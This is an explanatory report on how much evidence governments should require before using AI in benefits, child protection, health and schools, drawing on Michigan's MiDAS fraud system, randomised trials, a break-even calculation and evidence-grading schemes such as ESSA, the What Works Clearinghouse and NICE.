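# What evidence to require before AI systems are deployed in high-stakes public services

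## High-stakes public services and what it means for an AI system to work

Governments are putting artificial intelligence (AI) into services people depend on, including unemployment and food benefits, schools, clinics, courts and child protection. A public service is high-stakes if government runs or funds it and a wrong decision can deprive a person of income, health, liberty, schooling or custody of a child. Before an agency lets AI influence such decisions, someone has to judge whether the evidence that it works is good enough. That evidence has to cover the whole system, which includes the AI model and its interface, instructions, data feeds, staff and procedures, because a good model can fail in a poorly organized office.

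Laws define "high-risk" or "high-impact" AI in their own ways, but in practice four things raise the stakes: how much harm a mistake does, whether it can be undone, how many people it affects, and whether those people can refuse the service or appeal. Repaying a benefit that was stopped by mistake does not undo the eviction that followed. Software differs from staff most in scale, because a misreading of a rule that would harm one caseworker's clients reaches every claimant at once when it is built into software. Some people also have no way to object. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied child protection in a US county where teams of social workers chose which reports of abuse to investigate. Families who were not investigated often never learned that anyone had reported them, and a child left in danger by such a choice cannot appeal it.

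Several of the newest systems deal with food aid. In Michigan, a tool named MiCARA checks applications to the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps about 36 million Americans buy food, for likely errors before a caseworker approves them. Nevada has bought software that gives cases a risk score, and Florida's legislature has approved $4 million for machine learning with the same aim, as Blake (2026) reported in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. Some states are introducing chatbots that answer questions about eligibility for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, and New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini on the intake of unemployment claims. States will have more to check under a new rule that requires many Medicaid recipients to work or volunteer 80 hours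 a month, or study at least half-time. PBS News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over timing of new work requirements* (2026) reports that it is still unclear when the rule will start.

Financial pressure explains some of the hurry to deploy AI. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the federal tax and spending law of 2025, will eventually require most states with a SNAP payment error rate of 6% or more to pay 5% to 15% of the cost of benefits. The national rate in fiscal year 2025 was 10.62%. That rate covers overpayments and underpayments but leaves out eligible people whom a state wrongly rejected, as States Newsroom's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) points out. A state could therefore lower its error rate while rejecting more eligible families.

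Michigan has publicly defended its AI tool for assessing SNAP payments by citing how many cases it has processed and what it has flagged. A senior official told state senators in March 2026 that the tool had read 17,500 cases in three months, and that about 1,500 reads had turned up more than $150,000 in potential payment errors. These numbers would be much the same whether most of the flags were right or wrong, and the state has not disclosed how often the tool flags a case incorrectly. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reported that a lawyer at the ACLU of Michigan, a civil liberties group, wanted to know "what evidence they have that it works properly", and the answer depends on what "works" means.

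### Three claims inside "it works"

The claim that an AI system works can mean three things, and each can be true while the next is false. The first is that the model is accurate, meaning that its output matches the right answer. The second is that staff or citizens do better with the system than without it, for instance by making fewer mistakes. The third is that people's outcomes improve, so that the patient recovers or the eligible family gets its money.

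Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, shows both gaps. Its tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to review a clinician's notes during a visit and warn of likely errors. In the first version, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. Penda's quality team audited 100 random cases, scored 85 of the outputs 4 or 5 out of 5, and judged none unsafe. Yet clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits, and the auditors saw many cases in which clinicians did not act on correct advice, so much of the model's accuracy did not benefit treatment.

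Penda then rebuilt the tool to run in the background and interrupt only for serious problems. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. When Penda phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

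The tool may still have helped patients. About 96% of them reported no such problem with or without it, which left little room for improvement, and a telephone answer is a crude measure of health. The error counts also call for caution, because the physicians judged the visits from written notes, and a tool that repeatedly prompts clinicians about their notes may improve the notes more than the care. Staff of Penda and of OpenAI, whose model the tool used, wrote the study. It gives a health ministry fairly good evidence that the tool reduces recorded errors, but not that it makes patients healthier.

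The distinction is becoming standard among evaluators. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) separates tests of the model, of users' engagement with the product, of changes in what users think and do, and of real-world outcomes. People can use a tool heavily and gain nothing from it. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised evaluations of social programmes, warns in its *AI Evidence Playbook* (2026) that engagement and technical performance data alone cannot show whether outcomes improve, and adds that completed studies are still scarce.

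In public benefits, an accurate model can still do little to improve outcomes. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance*, one in three applicants is denied for not completing the process rather than for being ineligible. A model that judged every completed application perfectly would not help these applicants.

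### Better than what?

Claims about users and outcomes need a comparator. The right comparator is usually the service as it runs without the AI system, and that service may be poor. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 44% of SNAP denials are incorrect, so a tool doesn't have to be perfect to be an improvement.

Whether an AI system appears to work can depend on what it is compared with. Magesh and colleagues tested a tool that drafts follow-up questions for unemployment claims in Colorado. Reviewers tended to prefer the model's drafts to those staff had previously sent. But when the same staff worked through old cases with the tool in some weeks and without it in others, the tool brought no measurable gain in quality or speed. An agency that saw only the first comparison could have concluded that the tool was worth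 buying.

In a randomised controlled trial (RCT), a lottery decides who gets the system. With enough cases, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, including things nobody recorded, so a later difference between them is due to the system or to chance, and statistics can put bounds on chance. Grimon and Mills ran such a trial, with a sample of 4,681, in a working child protection service. Teams could look at a computer-generated risk score from 1 to 20 for a random set of the families in incoming reports. The comparator was the teams' usual decision-making, without the score, for the other families. Hospital admissions of children for injuries were 21% lower where teams had access to the score, although the overall rate of investigation did not change. The score predicted the chance that a child would later go into foster care, but workers did not simply follow it. They seem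 to have asked the more useful question of where a visit would help, so testing the score alone could not have predicted the effect on admissions.

The same trial found that an index of harm to children fell by 0.05 standard deviations (SD). The standard deviation is the typical spread of scores around their average, and an effect size in SD is the difference between two groups divided by that spread. If test marks have an SD of 15 points and tutoring raises the average by 3 points, the effect is 0.2 SD. Measuring effects in SD lets researchers compare studies that used different tests. On a bell-shaped scale, 0.05 SD would move an average person only from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. But a small effect in SD can hide important changes when, as with serious harm to children, the outcome is rare and concentrated. Grimon and Mills found that access to the score protected children from the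 worst 1% of the range. Effects in SD are best read alongside a count of people.

Where a lottery is impossible, researchers use a quasi-experiment, which estimates the effect with a comparison group that was not chosen by lot. They may compare offices that adopted a tool early with similar offices that had not, or people just above a cut-off score with people just below it. The groups may differ for other reasons. For example, offices that volunteer early may have better managers. Cut-off comparisons are often more convincing, but they measure the effect only for cases near the cut-off. Because the groups in a quasi-experiment may differ, schemes that sort studies into evidence tiers generally put RCTs on top.

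Even a flawless RCT measures an effect only under the conditions in which it took place. Efficacy is the effect under good conditions, with keen staff, light caseloads and the developer on call, while effectiveness is the effect in ordinary service, with a backlog and new recruits. The Nairobi result falls somewhere between the two. The clinics were real and busy, but the tool's effect grew after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use it, so a health service that merely switched the software on might see a smaller effect.

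### Michigan's fraud system, 2013 to 2015

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find fraud, set penalties and collect the money, in many cases with no human involvement. According to Magesh and colleagues, the state falsely accused more than 20,000 claimants. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) gives a figure of about 40,000.

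MiDAS ran on "logic trees", fixed rules that the agency had written, rather than on AI in the current sense. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how they worked in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. When an employer's wage records did not fit a claim, the program sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant failed to answer within 10 days online, or 14 on paper, the program found by default that they had committed intentional fraud. It made the same finding if they ticked certain answers, even if they also indicated that the mistake was innocent. The program had no way to determine intent. It then demanded the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times the amount. If the claimant did not pay, the program intercepted their tax refunds, and the agency then took a share of their wages. Patti Cahoo, who had not answered a questionnaire on the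 agency's website, received a bill for $34,475, including a penalty of $28,380.

The arithmetic was also faulty. Employers reported pay by the quarter, and the agency spread the total evenly over the weeks. Suppose someone earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other seven. Averaged over 13 weeks, the pay comes to $500 a week, so the claimant appears to have worked during all seven weeks of the claim. In one batch of cases, this averaging accounted for 72% of the findings that the agency later reversed, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

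Estimates of MiDAS's error rate vary with the cases reviewed. The most quoted figure, 93%, comes from an early check of some 22,000 findings. The fullest count, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), covers 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had decided alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator. The two groups may have differed from the start, so the gap does not measure the effect of human review. Still, 44% is a very high reversal rate for cases that a person had handled, and one likely reason is that staff could use the same logic trees as the computer to decide cases. The agency also said that in most of the reversals the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. MiDAS might therefore have passed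 a test of how well it detected overpayments, even though it would have badly failed the same test for fraud.

Appeals did not expose the problem early. Only 4,955 of the fraud cases from those years, about 7%, were appealed, and many claimants first heard of the finding after the deadline to appeal had passed. An agency would have been wrong to treat the low number of appeals as a sign of accuracy.

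The agency's consultants had advised that an examiner should review the program's decisions, and one of its officials, Stephen Geskey, testified that he had recommended against the fraud rules without success. Its director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, who took over after the launch, said of MiDAS that "it did what we thought it was to do", according to a later opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. That may be true, but software can match its specification exactly while the specification is wrong, so this is a weaker sense of "works" than accuracy. Carefully checking a few hundred findings by hand before issuing any penalties would very probably have caught both the default rule and the averaging. Instead, the agency in effect tested the program on claimants until August 2015, when the director had the automatic decisions switched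 off after staff told her that MiDAS was finding fraud too often.

The agency began refunding $20.8 million. More than 1,000 of the people it had pursued declared bankruptcy, and others lost homes or still fail credit checks. About 3,000 plaintiffs won another $20 million in a settlement that a court approved in January 2024, after nearly nine years.

### An invented agency

In this simplified, invented example, an agency decides 120,000 benefit claims a year, 12,000 of them (10%) from people who are not eligible. It is considering an AI tool that flags doubtful claims and drafts reasons before a caseworker decides. Currently, 10% of the agency's decisions are wrong, also 12,000 a year.

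The two figures of 12,000 count different things. The wrong decisions include payments to people who do not qualify and refusals of people who do, and the total does not show how many there are of each. The agency could match a vendor's promise of "90% accuracy" by approving every claim without checking. It would still get exactly 10% wrong, but all of the errors would be overpayments and no eligible person would be refused.

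The model is accurate if it flags the 12,000 ineligible claims and not the other 108,000. Caseworkers do better with it if they make fewer than 12,000 wrong decisions a year, without shifting the remaining errors onto eligible people. Outcomes improve if more eligible claimants get the right money in time to pay the rent. Accurate flags might not reduce the number of wrong decisions if caseworkers ignore them. The number might even rise if a fluent draft leads caseworkers to refuse eligible claimants they would otherwise have approved.

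## Deciding how much evidence to ask for

An agency considering an AI tool can make two mistakes. It can deploy a tool that does harm, or hold back one that would have prevented errors in the existing service. The first mistake leaves victims who can sue, as they did in Michigan. The second is harder to see, because nobody can identify the claimants who would have been paid correctly if the agency had used the tool. More evidence makes the first mistake less likely, but gathering it takes time, and if the tool is good, the errors it would have prevented continue during the delay.

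### A break-even calculation

Suppose the invented agency with 12,000 wrong decisions a year has an AI tool that is either good, preventing 2,400 wrong decisions a year, or bad, adding 3,600. The agency is planning for the next three years. It can deploy the tool now, or run a six-month trial and deploy only if the tool proves good. For simplicity, assume that the trial's result is always correct and that the tool affects no decisions during the trial.

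Let p be the chance, on present knowledge, that the tool is good. Deploying now prevents 3 × 2,400 = 7,200 errors if the tool is good and adds 3 × 3,600 = 10,800 if it is bad. Running the trial first prevents 2.5 × 2,400 = 6,000 errors if the tool is good and changes nothing if it is bad. On average, deploying now does better when

7,200p − 10,800(1 − p) > 6,000p

which simplifies to 1,200p > 10,800(1 − p), or p > 0.9. The agency should skip the trial only if it is more than 90% sure that the tool is good. Waiting forgoes six months of a good tool, or 1,200 errors prevented, while rushing risks three years of a bad one, or 10,800 errors added. The second number is nine times the first, so the odds that the tool is good have to be better than nine to one.

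Now suppose the agency would notice a bad tool and withdraw it after six months. Rushing then risks only 1,800 added errors. The condition becomes 1,200p > 1,800(1 − p), so the threshold falls to 60%.

Both results come from one formula. If a good tool prevents b errors a year, a bad one adds h, the trial lasts T years and a bad tool would stay in use for D years, then deploying now wins when

p > hD / (hD + bT)

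A good tool is running after the trial in either case, so the three-year plan matters only because it limits D. In the table, the trial stays at six months and only D changes.

| Time a bad tool stays in use | Wrong decisions it adds | Deploy now only if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 900 | 43% |
| 6 months | 1,800 | 60% |
| 12 months | 3,600 | 75% |
| 22 months | 6,600 | 85% |
| 36 months | 10,800 | 90% |

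Michigan's fraud system made automatic decisions for 22 months, although it accused people from the start.

The thresholds also depend on the assumption that the trial is perfect. If the trial would reject one good tool in five and pass one bad tool in twenty, the 90% threshold would drop to 81% and the 60% threshold to 42%, because waiting for a trial that may reject a good tool is worth less. Accounting for the tool's use during the trial changes the thresholds less. If half the claims went through the tool in those six months, the 90% threshold would rise to 94% and the 60% threshold would stay the same.

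The number with the least support is p, because an agency rarely has a sound basis for being 90% sure. Favorable reviews should raise p somewhat, but they do not justify near certainty. The Colorado tool received favorable reviews and then brought no measurable gain.

### What should raise or lower the bar

The value of h also depends on how severe the errors are. The calculation counts all errors equally, but a bad tool might add wrongful refusals while a good one mostly prevents small overpayments. If the agency considers each added error three times as harmful as each prevented one, the 60% threshold rises to 82%. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) also asks for stronger justification when a system imposes a burden, such as detention before trial, than when it offers an opportunity, such as a university place.

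An agency should also need less evidence when errors are easy to correct, provided people really obtain the correction. An error that the agency corrects within days, with back pay, should count for much less than one that makes a family lose its home. An appeal route that few claimants use should do little to reduce the evidence required.

The confidence threshold for deploying a tool does not depend on the agency's size. An agency ten times larger would prevent ten times as many errors with a good tool and add ten times as many with a bad one, so the ratio of benefit to harm stays the same. But a wrong decision also results in ten times as many errors, while the cost of a trial grows much less. A large agency can therefore justify spending far more on evidence.

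How quickly harm shows determines D, and it is easy to overestimate. In 2017, Epic, a large US health technology company, released a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a tool ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the tool before a 2021 study found an AUC of 0.63, as Wang and colleagues recount. The problem took about four years to find even though hospitals track patients closely. A wrongly refused claimant who gives up is even harder to detect, so an agency should assume quick detection only if it has already arranged the necessary monitoring.

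The quality of the current service mainly affects b, because a good tool can prevent more errors in a service that makes many. If the hypothetical tool prevented 4,800 errors a year instead of 2,400, the 90% threshold would drop to 82%.

### How bad is the service now?

Official statistics on public services can mislead in either direction. For SNAP, the usual figure comes from federal reviews of cases in which a state denied, ended or suspended benefits. *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*, from FNS, the federal agency that oversees the program, gives a national error rate of 44.5% for fiscal year 2023. That is close to the 44% of denials that Magesh and colleagues call incorrect. But the federal rate also counts late or unclear letters and missed procedural steps. The decision itself was inaccurate in 17% of the cases.

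Faulty letters do harm, because people can hardly contest a refusal they do not understand, but better judgments of eligibility would not fix the letters. An agency that took 44.5% as its rate of wrong decisions would overstate the room for improvement by a factor of about 2.6. If it raised its estimate of b to match, it would wrongly lower the threshold in the example from 90% to about 77%.

Case and procedural error rates also vary widely among states. NCDHHS's *State-Reported Case and Procedural Error Rate Summary* (2026) puts the national rate at 36.38% for October 2025 to March 2026, with South Dakota at 6.49% and Georgia at 82.81%. The same software could have far more errors to correct in one state than in another.

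In Britain, the success rate of benefit appeals overstates how often the original decisions are wrong. *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports that claimants won 67% of the hearings on Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, between April and June 2026. But DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), from the department that pays the benefit, reports that tribunals overturned only 3% of initial decisions made after an assessment from 2021 to 2025. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 67% figure is far higher than the overall error rate. The 3% figure is probably too low, because many people with a wrong decision never reach a hearing, and the department changed 19% of appealed initial decisions in the claimant's favor before the tribunal heard them. To get a sound baseline, the agency would have to check a random sample of decisions.

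Delay is easier to measure. British benefit appeals that ended in that quarter had taken 37 weeks on average. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) took 194.7 days on average to reach a first decision on a disability claim between October 2025 and April 2026, and 852,875 people were waiting. Two years earlier the average was 229.5 days. An agency that had introduced an AI tool in the meantime might have credited it with the whole improvement. A comparison group measured at the same time is therefore stronger evidence than a baseline from before the launch.

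### Putting the burden of proof on the deployer

Wang and colleagues want developers and agencies to show that a system is justified before deploying it, and they doubt that some uses can be justified at all. They criticize "predictive optimization", in which machine learning predicts something about a person's future and the prediction guides a decision about that person, as when a court sets bail according to the predicted chance of re-arrest. They checked eight prominent systems, including one that screens reports of child abuse, against seven objections. One objection is that an accurate prediction may not show which action would help. Another is that the thing predicted may be a poor stand-in for what matters, as when a health program used the cost of patients' care to represent their need for it.

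Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence of every flaw in every system they examined. Some of that evidence came from similar systems or from their own analysis, so it is stronger evidence that the flaws are common than that they are unavoidable. They concluded that such systems should count as illegitimate until the developer has answered each objection. At present, civil society groups usually have to show that a system does harm, although developers and agencies hold most of the data that could settle the matter. Grimon and Mills's child protection trial suggests that a developer can sometimes meet the burden of proof, since injury admissions were lower where teams could see a score much like those Wang and colleagues distrust most.

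Their definition does not cover the invented agency's tool, which judges whether a person is eligible now rather than predicting what the person will do. They explicitly exclude software that applies existing eligibility rules. But their reasons for demanding more evidence still apply to the tool: a government runs the service, the consequences are severe, and claimants cannot go to a competitor.

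The calculation supports them if harm would be slow to show, because an agency with little more than a vendor's figures cannot honestly claim 90% confidence. It may not support them if harm would show quickly. Suppose the agency has good reason to put p at 80% and would withdraw a bad tool within six months. Deploying now prevents 5,400 errors on average, while running the trial first prevents 4,800, so requiring the trial results in 600 more wrong decisions. If nobody funded the trial, the burden of proof would act as a ban, and many more wrong decisions would result.

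Justin Reich, who studies education technology at MIT, uses history to argue for caution. In an article that Stuff republished from The Conversation, he writes that he has never found a school system that adopted a new digital technology rapidly and "saw durable benefits for their students". He also describes his own mistake of teaching students, from 2003, to judge websites with checklists of features such as citations and an "about" page. The method seemed reasonable, and teachers had spent nearly two decades on it. Research published in 2019 showed that people who used such methods did very badly at telling true from false, while experts quickly left a page to see what other sources said about it.

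Reich's first observation rests on one expert's knowledge of cases. It suggests that adopting early brings little benefit, but it does not show that slow adopters did better. The checklist story is a reason to choose a lower p when a tool's only support is that it seems sensible. If p is 50% and a bad tool would stay in place for three years, deploying now adds 1,800 errors on average, while running the trial first prevents 3,000.

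### Counting the cost of delay

The opposite argument is about people who are already waiting. As of 2017, injured US veterans waited an average of five to seven years for a decision on a disability appeal, and Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that about 7% died before getting one. The existing service was dangerous for these people, and nobody had to prove it safe before it could continue.

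Hiring is often too slow to help. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation as Due Process*, describe what happened when the pandemic pushed new unemployment claims to between 11 and 33 times their usual level. Under the federal funding formula, Minnesota would have needed about 4,000 staff, but it had about 1,500. In California, experienced staff had to leave their cases to train new recruits, and some tasks took two to five times as long. Nationally, the share of first payments that arrived within three weeks fell from about 90% to nearly 50%, and did not rise above 80% until 2023.

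In the example, each month of waiting leads to 200 wrong decisions that a good tool would have prevented, while each month of using a bad tool adds 300. A six-month trial is therefore easy to defend, but a longer one is much harder to justify. If proof took two years, the 90% threshold would fall to 69%. If proof could not arrive within the three years, the agency would have to choose between deploying and doing nothing, and the threshold would be 60%. This matters for schools, where Reich expects rigorous evidence on AI to take a decade or more. In the meantime, he recommends quick local checks, such as comparing lab reports from before and after students began using AI. These checks provide weak evidence, but they are better than guessing until rigorous evidence arrives. Another problem with a long trial is that the vendor may replace the model before it ends.

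But a service's failings are not evidence that a particular tool works, and an overworked office may be the least able to notice the software's mistakes. The present service's error rate shows how much there is to gain, while p depends on evidence about the tool. Ho and colleagues document the failings of US benefits offices at length, but they call the choice between a failing service and reckless automation a false one, and they do not conclude that agencies should skip testing.

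### Permission in stages

Magesh and colleagues favor "graduated implementation strategies rather than binary deployment decisions". In their Colorado sandbox trial, staff used the system on cases where no real decision depended on the result. They concluded that even a careful sandbox trial cannot fully predict what happens in the working service.

Suppose the invented agency starts by using the tool on a tenth of its claims for six months. A bad tool would add 180 errors before the agency stopped it, compared with 1,800 if the agency used it on every claim. A good tool would prevent 120 errors, compared with 1,200. If the agency would learn equally fast either way, a small first stage is better when p, the probability that the tool is good, is below 60%, and full deployment is better when p is above 60%. On average, then, staging does no better than the better of the two extremes.

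An agency would probably learn faster from a partial deployment than from a full one, because it could compare claims decided with the tool to claims decided without it. Suppose p = 80% and a bad tool would go undetected for three years under full deployment. Full deployment then prevents 3,600 errors on average. Using the tool on half the claims for six months, then on all or none depending on the result, prevents 5,100.

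All this depends on the agency being able to stop the rollout. If it has already dismissed the staff who did the work by hand, the first stage is only the start of a full rollout. A gate is a point at which a rollout halts unless evidence named in advance has appeared. It works best when someone outside the agency controls the money. Ho and colleagues give an early example. In 1989 the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, tried out software that guided its telephone staff through the questions to ask taxpayers. Early results suggested a 21% improvement in accuracy. Congress's audit office then found that the agency had not checked whether staff used the software properly, or at all, and the White House budget office refused to fund more of the experiment without further testing.

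### Rights that totals cannot override

Suppose the tool prevents 4,000 overpayments a year and causes 1,600 wrongful refusals. It cuts total errors by 2,400, the same as the good tool in the calculation. But the 1,600 people it harmed never agreed to be harmed for the sake of a more accurate service. A patient can usually decline an experimental drug, whereas a claimant who needs the money has to accept whatever process the agency uses. If most of the 1,600 were disabled, or had submitted documents in a foreign language, the agency might also be breaking discrimination law even though its total errors fell.

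Legal rights belong to each person separately. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that ending public benefits without proper safeguards violates the constitutional right to due process. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it told courts to weigh three things when deciding which safeguards are required: what the person stands to lose, the risk of a wrongful loss and how much additional safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest, including cost. This test allows some calculation, and Ho and colleagues argue that an agency cannot apply it honestly without measuring its error rate. But a low error rate does not entitle the agency to accuse someone of fraud without evidence of intent, as Michigan's system did. Before comparing totals, an agency should therefore check that a tool respects people's rights to notice, reasons, appeal and equal treatment,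 and no value of p makes up for failing to respect them.

Lawsuits are a poor substitute for that check. According to Ho and colleagues, a Michigan court found that using untested automated decisions violated the state constitution. But in the federal case, the court refused to let the claimants sue as a class, four plaintiffs remained, and the judges focused more on the wording of the notices the plaintiffs had received than on how the system worked.

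Keeping the old service can be unlawful too. Missouri's SNAP agency had so few staff that many applicants could not get the interview the rules required, and it denied their applications for not having had one. At one office, the wait was over two hours. A federal court ordered monitoring of how quickly the agency answered calls and offered interviews.

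## Grading the evidence: tiers from education, health and social policy

To use the break-even calculation, an agency must estimate p, the chance that the tool is good, and should base that estimate on studies of the tool. Schools, health services and crime researchers had to judge studies of products and programs long before vendors offered them AI. Several developed evidence tiers, which grade a product or program by the strength of the studies behind it. The best-known tiers come from the Every Student Succeeds Act (ESSA), the main US federal law on schools, passed in 2015.

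### The four ESSA tiers

The law reserves some federal money for "evidence-based" products and programs, and a product can qualify in four ways.

| Tier | Evidence required | Sample and setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1, strong | At least one well-designed, well-run experiment, normally an RCT, that found a statistically significant benefit | At least 350 students at more than one site; both the students and the settings overlap with those where the school will use the product |
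| 2, moderate | The same from a quasi-experiment | The same size and number of sites; either the students or the settings overlap |
| 3, promising | The same from a correlational study that adjusts for differences between users and non-users | No conditions |
| 4, demonstrates a rationale | Good research suggesting that the product is likely to help, and an effort to study its effects | No conditions |

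By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Tier 3 is much weaker than Tiers 1 and 2. A reading app could earn Tier 3 if heavy users score higher than light users after adjusting for last year's marks and family income, even though the heavy users may simply have been more motivated.

The conditions on samples and settings come from Education Department guidance, under which a product also loses its place in the top tiers if strong evidence from other studies shows that it does harm. Studies that found no effect do not count against it, which makes a grade weaker evidence about p. Suppose that 30% of tools of some kind work, that a trial detects a working tool 80% of the time, and that a useless tool has a 2.5% chance of a significant result in its favor. If the vendor ran only one trial and it was positive,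 the chance that the tool works is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.0175), or 93%. If the vendor ran five trials and needed only one success, a useless tool had a 12% chance of getting it, and the chance that a tool with the same Tier 1 grade works is only 78%.

Grants for turning around struggling schools can pay only for products in the top three tiers. For most other purposes Tier 4 is enough.

### Which studies count

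An RCT can provide very little evidence, so the What Works Clearinghouse (WWC), which the Education Department's research arm set up in 2002, rates individual studies. A study that "meets standards without reservations" can support Tier 1, and one that meets them "with reservations" can support Tier 2. The ratings depend largely on attrition, baseline equivalence and confounding.

Attrition is the loss of participants before the final measurement, and it can make a useless program look effective. Suppose 100 students chosen by lot get an AI tutor that has no effect, and another 100 go without. The 20 weakest students in the tutor group give up and miss the final test, and everyone else takes it. If scores are normally distributed, losing the bottom fifth raises the group's average by 0.35 SD, so the tutor appears to have a large effect. The WWC considers both the total loss, here 10%, and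 the gap between the two groups' loss rates, here 20 percentage points. At a total loss of 10%, it accepts a gap of about 6 points, or about 11 if reviewers think the program itself is unlikely to have caused people to drop out. It chose these limits to keep the likely bias below 0.05 SD.

An RCT that loses too many people can still count, with reservations, if the researchers show that the groups they analyzed were similar at the start. This test, called baseline equivalence, is the same one that ordinary quasi-experiments must pass. The WWC accepts a difference of up to 0.05 SD, or up to 0.25 SD if the analysis adjusts for it, and rejects the study if the difference is larger. On a test with an SD of 15 points, the limits are 0.75 and 3.75 points. Such a study never earns the top rating because groups that match on test scores may still differ in motivation.

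The WWC calls a study confounded when something other than the product coincides completely with one of the groups. If one school uses the tutor and another does not, nobody can separate the effect of the tutor from the effect of the school. More data will not help, because comparing 5,000 claims from one benefits office with 5,000 from another still compares only two offices. A government pilot that compared a single office using the system with one other office would fail on this ground alone.

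The What Works Clearinghouse's *Study Review Protocol* (2025) excludes tests that individual teachers or schools wrote. It also excludes findings that are not public, so a vendor's confidential results would not count.

Few studies of AI meet standards like the WWC's. Walker, Fesler and colleagues, a Stanford group that reviews research on generative AI in education, used criteria based on the WWC's handbook for their November 2026 update. Of 868 new papers, 201 were RCTs or quasi-experiments, and 32 of those (16%) met the standard. That rate is rough, because a language model did the first screening and some of the other studies may have failed on relevance rather than rigor. It still suggests that a buyer should not assume a study meets the standard because a brochure calls it a "randomised trial".

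### The Clearinghouse after the cuts of 2025

In February 2025 the Trump administration cancelled many of the Education Department's research contracts, including some for the WWC, people familiar with the programs told Education Week. One WWC contract, worth $23.3 million, had been running for less than a month, according to the page for *What Works Clearinghouse Supporting and Analyzing Grantee Evaluations*. The WWC's parent, the Institute of Education Sciences, lost 170 of its 192 staff within a year. In December 2026 GAO, Congress's audit office, also reported in *Institute of Education Sciences* that the institute had since hired at least nine people, at least seven of whom it had previously let go, and still had no strategic plan.

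The WWC has nevertheless resumed work. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Updated Study Review Protocol and new study reviews available* (2026) announced 271 new reviews between October 2025 and early February 2026, and reviewers are now trying out language models as assistants. But the reviews may not continue. The institute's reform plan, published in the same month (Institute of Education Sciences, 2026), recommends that the WWC stop reviewing individual studies and products and concentrate on its popular guides for teachers. Reviews of comprehensive products can take up to three years, and many users now turn to search engines and AI for evidence instead. Cara Jackson, a researcher who lost her job at one of the institute's partner organizations, agreed with parts of the plan but told Mahnken (2026), in *A Year After Deep Cuts, Can the Institute for Education Sciences Remake Itself?*,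 that dismissing the staff and then proposing reforms was a "strange sequence".

A school district considering a new AI product should not count on the federal government to rate the evidence for it. But the rating rules are public, and the Stanford group has shown that outsiders can apply them.

### Grading by function, and grading any program

ESSA's tiers classify products by the evidence they already have. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises Britain's health service on what is worth paying for, instead classifies digital health technologies by function to determine what evidence they need. Its evidence standards framework, revised in 2022 to cover AI, has three tiers. Tier A covers software that helps run the service, such as staff rosters. Tier B covers tools that help people communicate, keep health diaries or stay healthy. Tier C covers tools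 that diagnose, treat or guide clinical decisions, where mistakes are most dangerous, and these need studies of their effectiveness. Under the framework, the company and the evaluator should also agree on a plan for tracking use and performance over time.

This comes close to what an agency with many AI tools needs, because a scheduling assistant and a fraud detector should not face the same test. A tool's function is not always obvious, though. Software that summarizes patient records could pass for administration, but a summary that turns a "possible drug reaction" into a "drug allergy" may change the treatment, as Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. They cite a study of 100 emergency visits in which 42% of the summaries by GPT-4, now an old model, contained invented material and 47% left out something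 clinically relevant, although the average potential for harm was low. Tools that summarize benefit files warrant the same caution.

The Maryland Scientific Methods Scale can grade evidence on almost any program. Criminologists at the University of Maryland devised it in the 1990s for a report to Congress on crime prevention. Level 1 is a correlation at a single point in time. Level 2 compares outcomes before and after the program, but has no comparable group that didn't receive it. Level 3 adds such a group, Level 4 compares many places or people while controlling for other differences, and Level 5 is an RCT. The recent drop in the average wait for a US disability decision would be Level 2 evidence for any AI tool introduced during that period. Grimon and Mills's child protection trial is Level 5.

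The Maryland team counted a program as working only if at least two studies at Level 3 or above found a significant benefit and most of the remaining evidence agreed. The team used the same rule to list programs that do not work. ESSA has no such list, so a product that failed every trial looks the same as one nobody has studied.

| Scheme | What it grades | What it leaves out | What follows from a low grade |
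|---|---|---|---|
| ESSA tiers | The best study of a product | Size of the benefit, cost, studies that found no effect | Some federal grants cannot pay for the product, but schools can buy it with other money |
| WWC ratings | Whether a study's design supports a claim about cause | Whether the effect is large enough to justify buying | The study cannot support the top two tiers |
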